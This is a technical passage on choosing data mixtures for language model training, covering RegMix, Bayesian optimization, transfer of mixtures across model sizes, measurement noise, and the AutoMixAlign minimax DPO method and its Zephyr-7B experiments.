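RegMix draws all its mixtures before seeing any results, so many runs test regions that turn out to be poor. Bayesian optimization chooses each mixture based on earlier results. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) models performance with a Gaussian process, which gives every untried mixture a predicted score and an uncertainty. Predictions are more certain near mixtures that have already been tested.

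The search next tries the mixture with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, counting any result below that score as zero improvement. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 72%. One candidate has a predicted accuracy of 72.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and another has 71.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their expected improvements are 0.25 and 0.57 points, so the search tries the second, because its larger standard deviation gives it a better chance of a large improvement despite its lower predicted accuracy.

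A further version also chooses the model size for each run. It ranks runs by expected information per unit of compute, so it starts almost entirely with small models and moves to larger ones later.

Chen, Ouyang and colleagues tested this on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained 460 models with 0.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters on mixtures of 17 datasets. They report that their search found the best mixture for the largest model more than 500% faster than RegMix. But their version of RegMix uses the linear formula, which Liu and colleagues had found clearly weaker than LightGBM. The scores in that comparison also differ by at most about half a percentage point, so the gain from finding the best mixture was fairly small.

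*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gets more data from each run by using the losses recorded during training as well as the final one. Its regression predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, mixture and loss. The main model's training starts with hand-set weights, and the mixture then changes five times. The developer either computes the whole schedule in advance or bases each change on the main model's losses, rescaled to be comparable with those of a small model.

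With 128 small models, the two RegMix-D variants averaged 47.9% and 48.2% on 13 tasks, compared with 47.4% for RegMix with 512. All 26 settings that Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix. However, RegMix-D both uses more data per run and varies the mixture over time, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes or measure how good a single fixed mixture from 128 runs would be.

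*MergeMix* (2026) avoids most of the training runs. It averages the parameters of trained models in different proportions and uses each merged model to estimate the effect of training on the corresponding data mixture. The paper reports results at least as good as those from exhaustive manual tuning, with orders of magnitude less compute.

### A search for a reward model with ten sources

No one appears to have published a regression search over mixtures of preference sources. The nearest work is *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025), which chooses mixture weights for supervised fine-tuning with a scaling law that predicts validation loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) constructs a preference mixture for DPO, but it uses rules to select pairs.

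Suppose a developer has ten preference sources with 125,000 pairs in total and wants to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 125,000 draws. A realistic proxy is a reward model built on a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter language model. A proxy of 1 million parameters is too small, because a reward model depends on what its base model learned in pretraining.

Each run trains this proxy for one pass on 20,000 pairs drawn from a random mixture. All runs start from the same pretrained model and use the same learning rate schedule. With 80 runs, the developer can fit the formula to 64 and test its predictions on the other 16. A linear formula for ten sources has ten free coefficients, and an exponential one has about a dozen. Fitting either should be possible with 64 runs, but that is probably too few for decision trees, since RegMix used about 30 runs per domain.

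The random mixtures must stay within the limits of the main run. If the smallest source has 2,000 pairs and each may appear at most twice, its weight cannot exceed 0.032. A weight of 0.10 would cause no repetition in a small run, but in the main run each pair would appear about six times. The cap also limits the smallest source to 640 pairs in any small run, so the search will give a poor estimate of its value.

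The formula predicts the Bradley-Terry loss on a target set of, say, 5,000 trusted pairs. The developer should divide the pairs into groups such as chat, safety, mathematics and code, and fit a separate formula to each group. This avoids the corner solutions of a single exponential and shows which abilities a mixture weakens. For example, in fine-tuning runs by Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model with the best overall average scored near the bottom on a standard coding test.

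The cost follows from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. If a pair takes 1,000 tokens, counting both responses and their prompts, the calculation is:

| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One small run | $6 \times (0.5 \times 10^9) \times (20 \times 10^6)$ | $6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 80 small runs | $80 \times 6 \times 10^{16}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
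| Scoring the target set 80 times | $80 \times 2 \times (0.5 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^6)$ | $0.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Main run | $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (125 \times 10^6)$ | $6 \times 10^{18}$ |

The search takes almost as much compute as the main run, whereas RegMix's search in pretraining takes about 2% as much. The absolute amount is still small, since a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish the search in about 14 hours, or perhaps twice that with the overhead of loading models and data. By comparison, the fine-tuning runs of Chen, Ouyang and colleagues averaged 28.5 processor-hours each, including evaluation.

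### Noise in the measurements

Accuracy on preference pairs is a noisy measure. If a reward model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ held-out pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, this is about 1.4 percentage points. If two models take separate tests of that size, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real improvement of 1 point would usually go undetected.

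Testing every model on the same pairs reduces noise, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ pairs, the standard error of a small difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The last column of this table assumes that $d$ is 10%.

| Held-out pairs | Error of one accuracy score | Error of a difference, separate tests | Error of a difference, same pairs |
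|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 4,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

A difference of 1 point between models reaches two standard errors at 4,000 pairs if the models are tested on the same pairs, but would take nearly 17,000 pairs per model if each were tested on a separate set.

Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it responds to every pair. If the preferred response's lead rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.37, but accuracy does not change. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy and its leads have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1. A second model's leads are 0.02 higher on average, and the difference between the two models' leads has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs. On 1,000 shared pairs, we would expect accuracy to rise by 0.7 points, or about 0.8 standard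 errors, and loss to fall by 0.008, or about 1.9 standard errors. Accuracy would need roughly six times as many pairs to give equally strong evidence.

But loss also depends on the scale of the scores. Two reward models can rank every pair identically but have different losses because one produces larger score differences. When the model is used to pick the best of several responses, this difference doesn't matter. The developer can remove most of it by multiplying each model's scores by a constant, fitted on separate pairs, before computing the loss. A few mislabelled target pairs can also dominate the average loss if a model is very confident about them, so the labels need careful checking.

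A larger test set does not reduce noise from training. Two runs with the same mixture draw different pairs in a different order, so their results differ. Repeating one mixture about five times gives a rough estimate of this noise. The regression reduces it by combining runs. With ten coefficients and 64 runs, the typical prediction error is about 40% of the noise in a single run, provided the formula has the right functional form.

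Picking the mixture with the highest measured score gives up the advantage of using the regression. If 80 mixtures were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the highest score would be about 1.7 points above the average by luck alone. The developer should therefore use the regression to choose a mixture, train new models with it and with the natural weights, and compare them on trusted pairs not used in the search.

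Even a careful search cannot locate the exact optimum. In the earlier example with chat and code, the best mixture and equal weights differed by less than 0.001 in loss. Given the variation between pairs assumed above, detecting that difference would take roughly 180,000 trusted pairs, more than the ten sources contain in total.

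## Whether pretraining mixtures hold at larger scale

RegMix assumes that mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. Ye and colleagues found that the order changes somewhat with model size, so they extrapolate from several sizes instead. Other researchers have since taken mixtures found with small models and used them to train larger models, with 410 million to 55 billion parameters. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because "transfer" can mean three different things.

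### Three strengths of transfer

The weakest claim is gain transfer, which means weights found with a proxy beat a baseline, such as the natural weights, on the main model. Rank transfer is stronger and means that if one mixture beats another on the proxy, it also beats it on the main model. The strongest claim is optimum transfer, which means the proxy's best mixture is also the main model's best.

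If small and large models ranked all mixtures in the same order, the best mixture at small scale would also be the best at large scale. But researchers measure rank correlation on a limited sample of mixtures, and even when the correlation is high, the top few can change places. That may not matter much, since mixtures close to the best one often have almost the same loss.

Captured gain shows how much of the possible improvement a transferred mixture delivers:

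$$\text{captured gain} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{transferred}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.60 with the baseline weights, 0.56 with the transferred mixture and 0.54 with its own best mixture. The transferred mixture then captures $0.04/0.06$, or two thirds, of the possible gain. A negative value means the transferred mixture is worse than the baseline.

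Finding the main model's own best mixture takes a full-size search, which a proxy is meant to avoid, so researchers have to use the best mixture they know of. If a better one exists, the true captured gain is lower than the calculated one. The ratio is also unreliable when the possible gain is small. With losses of 0.600, 0.596 and 0.594, the ratio is again two thirds, but an error of 0.002 in the middle figure could move it to one third or to one.

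### Gains over a baseline

DoReMi's step from 280 million to 8 billion parameters was an early case of gain transfer. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, found another with a different kind of search. They train one small model on each source, blend the models' predictions and look for the blend that fits the target set best:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(x)$$

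Here $p_i(x)$ is the probability that the model trained on source $i$ assigns to target text $x$, and $n$ is the number of target texts. The blending weights then serve as mixture weights. The reasoning is that an ideal model of mixed text would give each passage the weighted average of the probabilities from ideal models of the sources. Finding the weights is a convex problem, and the method needs only one small training run per source.

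Thudi and colleagues searched for weights over seven data sources using proxy models of 160 million parameters. The proxy runs together took 0.15% as much compute as the main run, which trained a model of 410 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens. On all four targets, the main model's loss was 1–5% lower than with natural or equal weights, and its accuracy was higher in most cases. They suggest that the weights may not depend on scale. But the main model was only 2.6 times as large as the proxies, and they did not search for the best mixture at that size, so the experiment supports only gain transfer, meaning that the mixture still improves on the baselines in the larger model.

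The theory behind this method does not apply to reward models. It requires every source to have the same distribution of inputs, which is trivially true when a model simply generates text. A reward model judges responses to a given prompt, and preference sources differ in their prompts.

*MergeMix* reports that in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on carefully chosen data, a mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model beat hand-tuned weights on a 16-billion-parameter one. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use only 1.4 billion of their parameters for each token, so the larger model can store more but does about the same amount of computation per token. The paper also gives a rank correlation of 0.92, but this compares merged models with trained ones, so it is not evidence that rankings carry over between model sizes.

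Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, tested RegMix across a much wider gap in model size. They used a 70-million-parameter model to find the mixture, then trained a 12-billion-parameter model, about 170 times as large, until it reached a set level on each of five simple question-answering skills. Averaged over three runs, training with RegMix's mixture took 40.1% fewer tokens than training with equal weights, or 23.8% fewer after counting the search. This is good evidence that the gain transfers to larger models, although the tasks are much narrower than ordinary pretraining.

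Gains found with small proxy models may also fail to carry over to larger ones. Yuan and colleagues searched with 1-million-parameter proxies and trained 1-billion-parameter main models on 150 billion tokens. RegMix beat hand-set weights in their general test but scored 4.6 points below them in the test built around code and company emails, so its captured gain there was negative.

### How well the order holds

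Proxy models can be too small to predict reliably how mixtures will rank at larger scale. Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter main models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and about 0.89 or more for those with at least 15 million. RegMix had apparently succeeded with 1-million-parameter proxies, but Chen and colleagues found that the model in its public code has closer to 15 million.

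How long proxies are trained also affects how well they rank mixtures. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 96 mixtures, with 50 billion tokens each. They also ranked the mixtures using proxies of the same size trained on less data. Averaged over general, coding and mathematics tests, the rank correlation with the full runs was 0.53 for proxies trained on 2 billion tokens and 0.82 for those trained on 12 billion. For the 2-billion-token proxies, the correlation was 0.85 on mathematics but only 0.12 on general tests, where mixtures score so similarly that noise can easily change their order.

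Among the best quarter of the mixtures, the average correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.57. Most of the drop comes from comparing only good mixtures, whose scores differ little. If proxy and main scores follow a joint normal distribution, an overall correlation of 0.82 should fall to about 0.58 in the top quarter, close to the 0.57 that Li, Zhao and colleagues measured.

The same assumption links rank correlation to captured gain. The best of 100 mixtures is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer picks the mixture that scores highest on the proxy, its expected score on the main model is about 2.5 times the correlation, in standard deviations above the mean. The table also shows the captured gain relative to a baseline one standard deviation better than the average mixture.

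| Rank correlation | Correlation in the best quarter | Captured gain over an average mixture | Captured gain over a good baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.29 | 53% | 22% |
| 0.73 | 0.46 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.82 | 0.58 | 82% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 90% | 83% |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.90 is therefore very useful, even though it often misses the best mixture. With a correlation of 0.40, the mixture it picks would only match the good baseline on average.

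### Whether the best mixture stays the best

There is much less support for optimum transfer. When Chen and colleagues fitted a formula to 30-million-parameter runs, they could compute exactly which mixture had the lowest predicted loss. But 1-billion-parameter models did better with a mixture closer to the natural weights $\alpha_0$, which came from minimising

$$\hat{L}(\alpha) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha \,\|\, \alpha_0)$$

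where $\hat{L}$ is the predicted loss and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two sets of weights differ. The better of the two penalties they tried was the larger, $\lambda = 0.05$. They blame errors in the fitted formula as well as differences between model sizes, so the result doesn't show that the true optimum moved. In practice, though, a developer has only the fitted formula and should not follow it all the way to its minimum.

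Choi and colleagues saw something similar in their audit. As they gave the RegMix search more compute, the chosen mixture kept improving on the 70-million-parameter model, but its results on the 12-billion-parameter model went up and down. With three runs, some of that variation could be chance.

Transferring a schedule worked better. The method records which skill lags furthest behind as the small model trains, and the large model is trained on the skills in the same order. This saved 35.3% of the tokens after accounting for the search, compared with 23.8% for RegMix. In a larger set of eight runs, replacing the schedule with its average mixture cut the saving from 35.1% to 20.1%.

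The earlier paper *AutoScale* (2024) reports that mixtures that do well at small scale may lose their advantage at larger scale. To correct for this, its method finds the best mixtures for small training budgets and extrapolates how they change as the budget grows. On GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, perplexity fell 28% faster than with the baselines. But in the general test by Yuan and colleagues, AutoScale scored about two points less than RegMix, which doesn't correct for scale.

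### Model capacity

One reason for the optimum to move is that a small model cannot learn everything in its training data. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, assume that training divides a model's capacity $M$ among several kinds of content in the way that lowers the training loss most. This leads to the approximate law

$$L(\alpha, M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{s_i(\alpha)^{p_i}\, M^{q_i}}$$

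where $s_i$ is the share of content type $i$ in the mixture and the other symbols are fitted constants. The exponent $q_i$ sets how quickly a larger model reduces the loss on that content.

With two content types and the same exponent $p$ for both, the best shares satisfy

$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\, M^{\,q_2 - q_1}\right)^{1/(1+p)}$$

If $q_1 = q_2$, model size has no effect on the best mixture. Otherwise, the best mixture shifts towards the content whose loss falls more slowly as models grow. For example, with $p = 0.5$, $q_1 = 0.1$ and $q_2 = 0.3$, if the best mixture for one model is half and half, the best mixture for a model 100 times as large should be 65% of the first content and 35% of the second.

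Li, Gu and Zhang looked for such differences by training three sizes of model on mathematics and general knowledge. The medium model achieved about 42% of the large model's improvement over the small one in mathematics but only 23% in knowledge, so knowledge had more left to gain from size. In their fitted law, the best weight for knowledge rises with model size, while the best weights for mathematics and code fall.

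They then fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mid-training mixture for one with 55 billion. The hand-designed baseline was strong because it was the best of many recipes tried on the large model itself. The last column treats the highest score as the best possible.

| Mixture for the 55-billion-parameter model | Average score | Captured gain |
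|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 0.496 | 0% |
| Best on small models, reused unchanged | 0.514 | 50% |
| Exponential law of Ye and colleagues | 0.519 | 64% |
| *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* | 0.526 | 83% |
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 | 100% |

The small-model mixture still beat the hand-designed one at larger scale, but it captured at most half of the possible gain, so it was not the best mixture at that scale. Both results need some caution because most of the advantage came from HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, where the score rose from 0.354 to 0.450. On the other six benchmarks, the two mixtures scored within about two points of each other.

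Other evidence suggests a smaller effect of size. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* compares two formulas. The additive law is

$$L = E + g(\alpha) + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. Only $g$ depends on the mixture, so the best weights are the same at every scale. In the joint law, $A$ and $B$ also depend on the mixture, and the best weights can change with both model size and data. The joint law always fits the small runs at least as well, since it contains the additive law as a special case.

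Neither law consistently predicted better on larger models. On GitHub code, the average error was 1.17% for the additive law and 2.51% for the joint law, while on scientific papers it was 2.09% and 1.62%. In a test with text and images, both laws were fitted to models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the mixtures they chose worked about equally well on an 8-billion-parameter model. Either the best mixture changed little between those model sizes, or the loss near it was too flat for the change to matter.

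### Data volume and repeated sources

The main run usually uses more data as well as a larger model. Yuan and colleagues found that the relative importance of some domains reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold. Loss curves fitted to short runs also gave poor predictions for two domains, Stack Exchange and Hacker News. *MergeMix*, however, reports that a new search halfway through mid-training gave nearly the same mixture as the search at the start.

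Repetition is one way data volume changes the best mixture. A weight that causes no repeats in a short proxy run can cause many in the main run. The proxy run then measures the value of fresh text, while the main model trains mostly on repeated text.

This could explain RegMix's failure on code and emails. The Pile contains less than a gigabyte of company emails, or very roughly 0.3 billion tokens. At a weight of only 10%, a run of 150 billion tokens would repeat them about 50 times, while a proxy run of 1 billion tokens would not complete one pass through them.

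Chen and colleagues tested where to apply a limit of four passes over any one source. When the limit applied to both the small runs and the final mixture, the main model's average loss on the test tasks was 0.786. When it applied only to the final mixture, the loss was 0.765, probably because the small runs covered a wider range of mixtures. With no limit on the final mixture, the search produced a mixture that needed five passes over one source, and the loss was 0.775.

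This result is a reason to reconsider part of the previous section's plan for ten preference sources, which kept every small run within the main run's limits. It may be better to let small runs give a scarce source more weight than those limits allow, as long as they don't repeat its pairs, and to apply the limits when choosing the final mixture. The formula would then be based on more information about how useful that source is.

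As Chen and colleagues relaxed the cap, the best mixture contained more software text and less literature, which had partly been replacing scarcer material. The best mixture therefore depends on the length of the main run, even at a fixed model size.

### Learning rate

Proxy results can also depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the ranking in loss and on benchmark tasks.

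They explain this with a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation data and $H$ the curvature of the validation loss. The change in validation loss is approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The first term rewards data whose gradient points in a useful direction. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and penalises steps that overshoot. Suppose dataset A has a first product of 1.0 and a curvature product of 10, while dataset B has 0.8 and 4. With $\eta = 0.01$, the loss falls by 0.0095 on A and 0.0078 on B, so A looks better. With $\eta = 0.1$, it falls by 0.05 on A and 0.06 on B, so B looks better.

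Developers usually compare datasets using identical training settings, then tune the main model's settings for the data they choose. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore tuned their larger models separately for each of 23 datasets, ten of which were mixtures of The Pile. The rank correlation between proxy and larger-model results was below 0.75 when the proxies used standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures when they used much smaller ones. The researchers recommend dividing the usual learning rate by 10 to 100.

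Chen and colleagues reached a correlation of about 0.90 without this change, but they trained their main models with one fixed recipe. They therefore tested whether a mixture remains good under that recipe, which is an easier test to pass than remaining good after separate tuning.

How far the advice applies to reward models is unclear. Developers often fine-tune them at learning rates of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, which are already tiny by pretraining standards. However, the safe range depends on the curvature of the loss, which may be quite different for a pretrained model with a new scoring layer. Wang, Wu and colleagues also used a single pass over the data in all their experiments, and they leave open how to design proxy runs when data repeats. A developer can at least repeat a few proxy runs at a third of the learning rate and check whether the mixtures rank in the same order.

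## AutoMixAlign and minimax mixing in DPO

A minimax search can adjust the mixture weights while the main model trains, so it needs no proxy model and the weights don't have to transfer from one model size to another. Researchers have tried this with DPO, first to weight groups of people and then datasets.

### Worst-group weighting for groups of people

A model trained on pooled preferences tends to fit the largest group best. To counter this, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, solve

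$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_{g} \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on pairs from group $g$. Each step draws a pair in proportion to group size and divides its loss by the group's share of the data, so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. An exponentiated-gradient update then raises the weight of groups with high losses.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in a country, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. They used a squared loss from a related method instead of the DPO loss. Over five random seeds, the worst-performing country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than with ordinary training. They expect little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and they warn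 that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

Preference datasets differ from these groups in two ways. First, the method adds the group to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each country, but a deployed reward model receives no label for the source a prompt resembles. Second, the weights rise with raw loss, which favours noisy sources because their loss cannot fall below the label-noise floor. That floor varies across public preference datasets but is probably similar for five countries' answers to one survey.

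### Specialists and clipped excess loss

AutoMixAlign (Corrado et al., ACL 2025) uses excess loss instead. The developer first uses DPO to train a separate specialist model on each source alone, and records the specialist's loss on every pair. The goal is a single main model that matches each specialist on that specialist's source.

Finding such a model directly is intractable, so the algorithm tries to shrink the largest shortfall. The obvious measure is the average excess loss on a source, set to zero if it is negative. But a small batch gives a biased gradient for this measure, because whether the average is negative depends on the whole source. Corrado and colleagues therefore set negative values to zero pair by pair:

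$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{i}\; \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{\ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_i, z),\, 0\}$$

Here $z$ is a preference pair, $\ell$ is the DPO loss and $\theta_i$ is the specialist for source $i$. The quantity in the sum is the clipped excess loss, which is a stricter standard than the average excess loss. For example, if the main model's loss is 0.2 above the specialist's on one pair and 0.2 below it on another, the average excess loss is zero but the average clipped excess loss is 0.1.

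DoReMi also clips the loss, but only when it updates the weights. It trains its proxy on the ordinary loss, while AutoMixAlign uses the clipped loss to train the main model as well. Once the model's loss on a pair falls to the specialist's level, that pair stops affecting the model unless its loss rises again.

At the start of training, the main model is a copy of the DPO reference model, so its loss is 0.693 on every pair. If the specialist's loss on a pair is 0.30, that pair contributes an excess loss of 0.393. If a pair is labeled wrongly and the specialist has learned the right preference from other pairs, the specialist's loss on it might be 0.90. The excess loss is then negative and is clipped to zero, so the wrong label has no influence.

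This protection disappears if the specialist has memorised the wrong label. Corrado and colleagues train each specialist for three epochs and measure its losses on the pairs it was trained on. They do not report how many wrong labels the specialists memorised, but their low learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ should limit memorisation.

### Reweighting and resampling

The reweighting version, AMA-R, samples equally from all sources and multiplies each source's average clipped excess loss by its weight. The weights follow the same exponentiated-gradient rule as in DoReMi, but the smoothing constant is 0.1 instead of 0.001, so with three sources no weight can fall below 0.033.

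The resampling version, AMA-S, uses the weights as sampling probabilities and counts every drawn pair equally, so it learns little about sources it rarely draws. EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices where only the chosen option's payoff is observed, corrects for this by dividing each observation by the probability of making it. Suppose a source has an excess loss of 0.2 and a one in ten chance of being drawn. The algorithm records 2.0 when it draws the source and zero otherwise, which averages to 0.2.

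AMA-S keeps a set of internal weights $q_i$ and updates them with

$$q_i' = q_i\, e^{\,\bar{e}_i / q_i}, \qquad q_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_i'}{\sum_j q_j'}, \qquad \alpha_i = (1-c)\, q_i^{\text{new}} + \frac{c}{k}$$

where $\bar{e}_i$ is the average clipped excess loss on the pairs from source $i$ in the batch. The original EXP3 draws one option at a time, whereas a batch of 256 pairs from two or three sources nearly always includes all of them. Dividing by $q_i$ then overcorrects in favour of sources with low weights. If two sources had constant excess losses of 0.10 and 0.05, the internal weights would settle at two thirds and one third. AMA-R would keep moving weight to the first source until it reached 0.95, the most that smoothing allows. AMA-S is therefore gentler than a true minimax search, at least with few sources.

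Resampling has a clear advantage when the sources are very unequal in size. Corrado and colleagues tested this with eleven sources, one large safety set and ten copies of a small coding set. The model trained with AMA-S soon produced almost no toxic responses, while the one trained with AMA-R peaked at 90% non-toxic. In one epoch of 12,500 draws, AMA-R shows each of the 250 coding pairs about 45 times, and a higher weight on safety cannot replace the safety pairs that AMA-R never draws. Natural weights would also have avoided the problem, since 80% of the draws would come from the safety set.

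### What the convergence theorem assumes

Corrado and colleagues prove that a simplified AMA-S approaches the best possible result for the worst source. After $T$ steps,

$$\max_i \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_i(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} \max_i L_i(\theta) + \epsilon$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model at step $t$. The error $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The same rate holds for AMA-R by an earlier proof for worst-group training.

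The proof treats training as a game in which one player picks the source and the other picks the model. It assumes the model player has low regret, meaning its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most $C\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$. Corrado and colleagues show that this holds for a linear model with squared error, where $C = 4\sqrt{2}$. No such guarantee exists for DPO on a language model with billions of parameters.

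The theorem also uses raw loss instead of clipped excess loss and assumes that no loss exceeds 1, although the DPO loss exceeds 1 whenever a model ranks a pair wrongly by a wide enough margin. The proof sets the smoothing constant to 0.5 and the step size for the weights to $1/(4k)$, while the experiments used 0.1 and 1. Even in the linear example, an error of 0.1 requires about 205,000 steps, while an epoch of the eleven-source test takes about 49 steps with batches of 256. The theorem makes the design more plausible, but the case for the method depends on the experiments.

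### Three experiments with Zephyr-7B

All three experiments start from Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate example answers. IFEval and AlpacaEval test helpfulness. IFEval checks whether responses follow precise instructions, and AlpacaEval measures the share of comparisons won against another model's responses. MBPP and HumanEval test coding, and Toxigen measures the share of non-toxic responses. All scores are percentages.

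The baselines are DPO with natural weights, DPO with equal weights, and a model made by averaging the specialists' parameters. They include neither a hand-tuned mixture nor a minimax search on raw loss.

The first experiment combines chat preferences from Chatbot Arena with coding preferences from CodeUltraFeedback.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
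| Before DPO | 35.30 | 8.64 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 36.08 |
| Chat specialist | 43.44 | 16.05 | 44.60 | 50.61 | 38.68 |
| Coding specialist | 35.86 | 9.93 | 52.16 | 57.32 | 38.82 |
| Natural weights | 39.74 | 15.23 | 37.77 | 47.82 | 35.14 |
| Equal weights | 42.51 | 11.20 | 36.33 | 51.83 | 35.47 |
| Averaged specialists | 42.14 | 11.51 | 48.56 | 55.49 | 39.43 |
| AMA-S | 43.44 | 15.61 | 51.08 | 50.61 | 40.19 |
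| AMA-R | 42.51 | 18.15 | 51.44 | 54.88 | 41.75 |

Both AMA versions beat the default mixtures by at least 4.7 points, but the defaults are surprisingly weak. They average below the model before DPO, and on MBPP they score below both specialists. A poor balance between chat and code would normally give a score between theirs, so something else probably went wrong, such as overfitting.

Averaging parameters was also more competitive than it appears in the table. With three quarters of the weight on the chat specialist, the averaged model scored 40.43, slightly above AMA-S, and needed no training beyond that of the specialists. However, its MBPP score fell, while AMA-S improved on that benchmark.

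The second experiment combines UltraFeedback for helpfulness with PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.30 | 8.64 | 51.60 | 31.85 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 42.51 | 17.59 | 36.10 | 32.07 |
| Safety specialist | 29.02 | 6.66 | 100.00 | 45.23 |
| Natural weights | 41.22 | 6.90 | 99.99 | 49.37 |
| Equal weights | 44.18 | 15.51 | 99.93 | 53.21 |
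| Averaged specialists | 39.37 | 12.21 | 99.96 | 50.51 |
| AMA-S | 44.55 | 16.88 | 99.99 | 53.81 |
| AMA-R | 44.55 | 16.21 | 99.74 | 53.50 |

Here equal weights do nearly as well as the search, trailing AMA-S by 0.6 points and AMA-R by 0.3. On IFEval, equal weights differ from either AMA version by two prompts out of 541. A developer who tried both defaults would have gotten almost all of the gain without a search.

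The third experiment adds the safety data to the chat and coding sources of the first.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.30 | 8.64 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 51.60 | 39.18 |
| Natural weights | 38.63 | 11.32 | 50.00 | 54.88 | 99.91 | 50.95 |
| Equal weights | 47.50 | 11.78 | 27.70 | 37.80 | 99.99 | 44.96 |
| Averaged specialists | 42.70 | 12.28 | 52.16 | 53.66 | 96.70 | 51.50 |
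| AMA-S | 43.62 | 13.04 | 55.76 | 53.66 | 99.80 | 53.18 |
| AMA-R | 48.43 | 17.77 | 54.32 | 55.49 | 95.91 | 54.38 |

Corrado and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.42%, which is the gap in percentage points between AMA-R and equal weights in the third experiment. About 94% of that gap comes from the two coding tests, on which the model with equal weights collapsed. Natural weights did much better here, and AMA-R leads them by 3.4 points.

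Equal weights beat the other default by 3.8 points in the second experiment and lost to it by 6.0 in the third. This reversal is the best argument for an adaptive method, which beat both defaults in every experiment, though sometimes only narrowly.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

AutoMixAlign both adapts the mixture weights and clips the training loss. Corrado and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes in their third experiment, where plain DPO averaged 50.95 with natural weights and 44.96 with equal weights.

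| Version | Resampling (AMA-S) | Reweighting (AMA-R) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.18 | 54.38 |
| Clipped loss, weights fixed and equal | 52.05 | 52.61 |
| Clipped loss, weights fixed at a search's average | 50.70 | 54.09 |
| Adaptive weights, training loss not clipped | 51.42 | 52.61 |

With equal weights, clipping alone raises the score from 44.96 to at least 52.05. That is more than 80% of the full method's gain over equal weights, and it requires no search for weights. Adaptive weights without clipping raise it by nearly as much. Either change is evidently enough to prevent the collapse in coding, and using both adds only one or two points.

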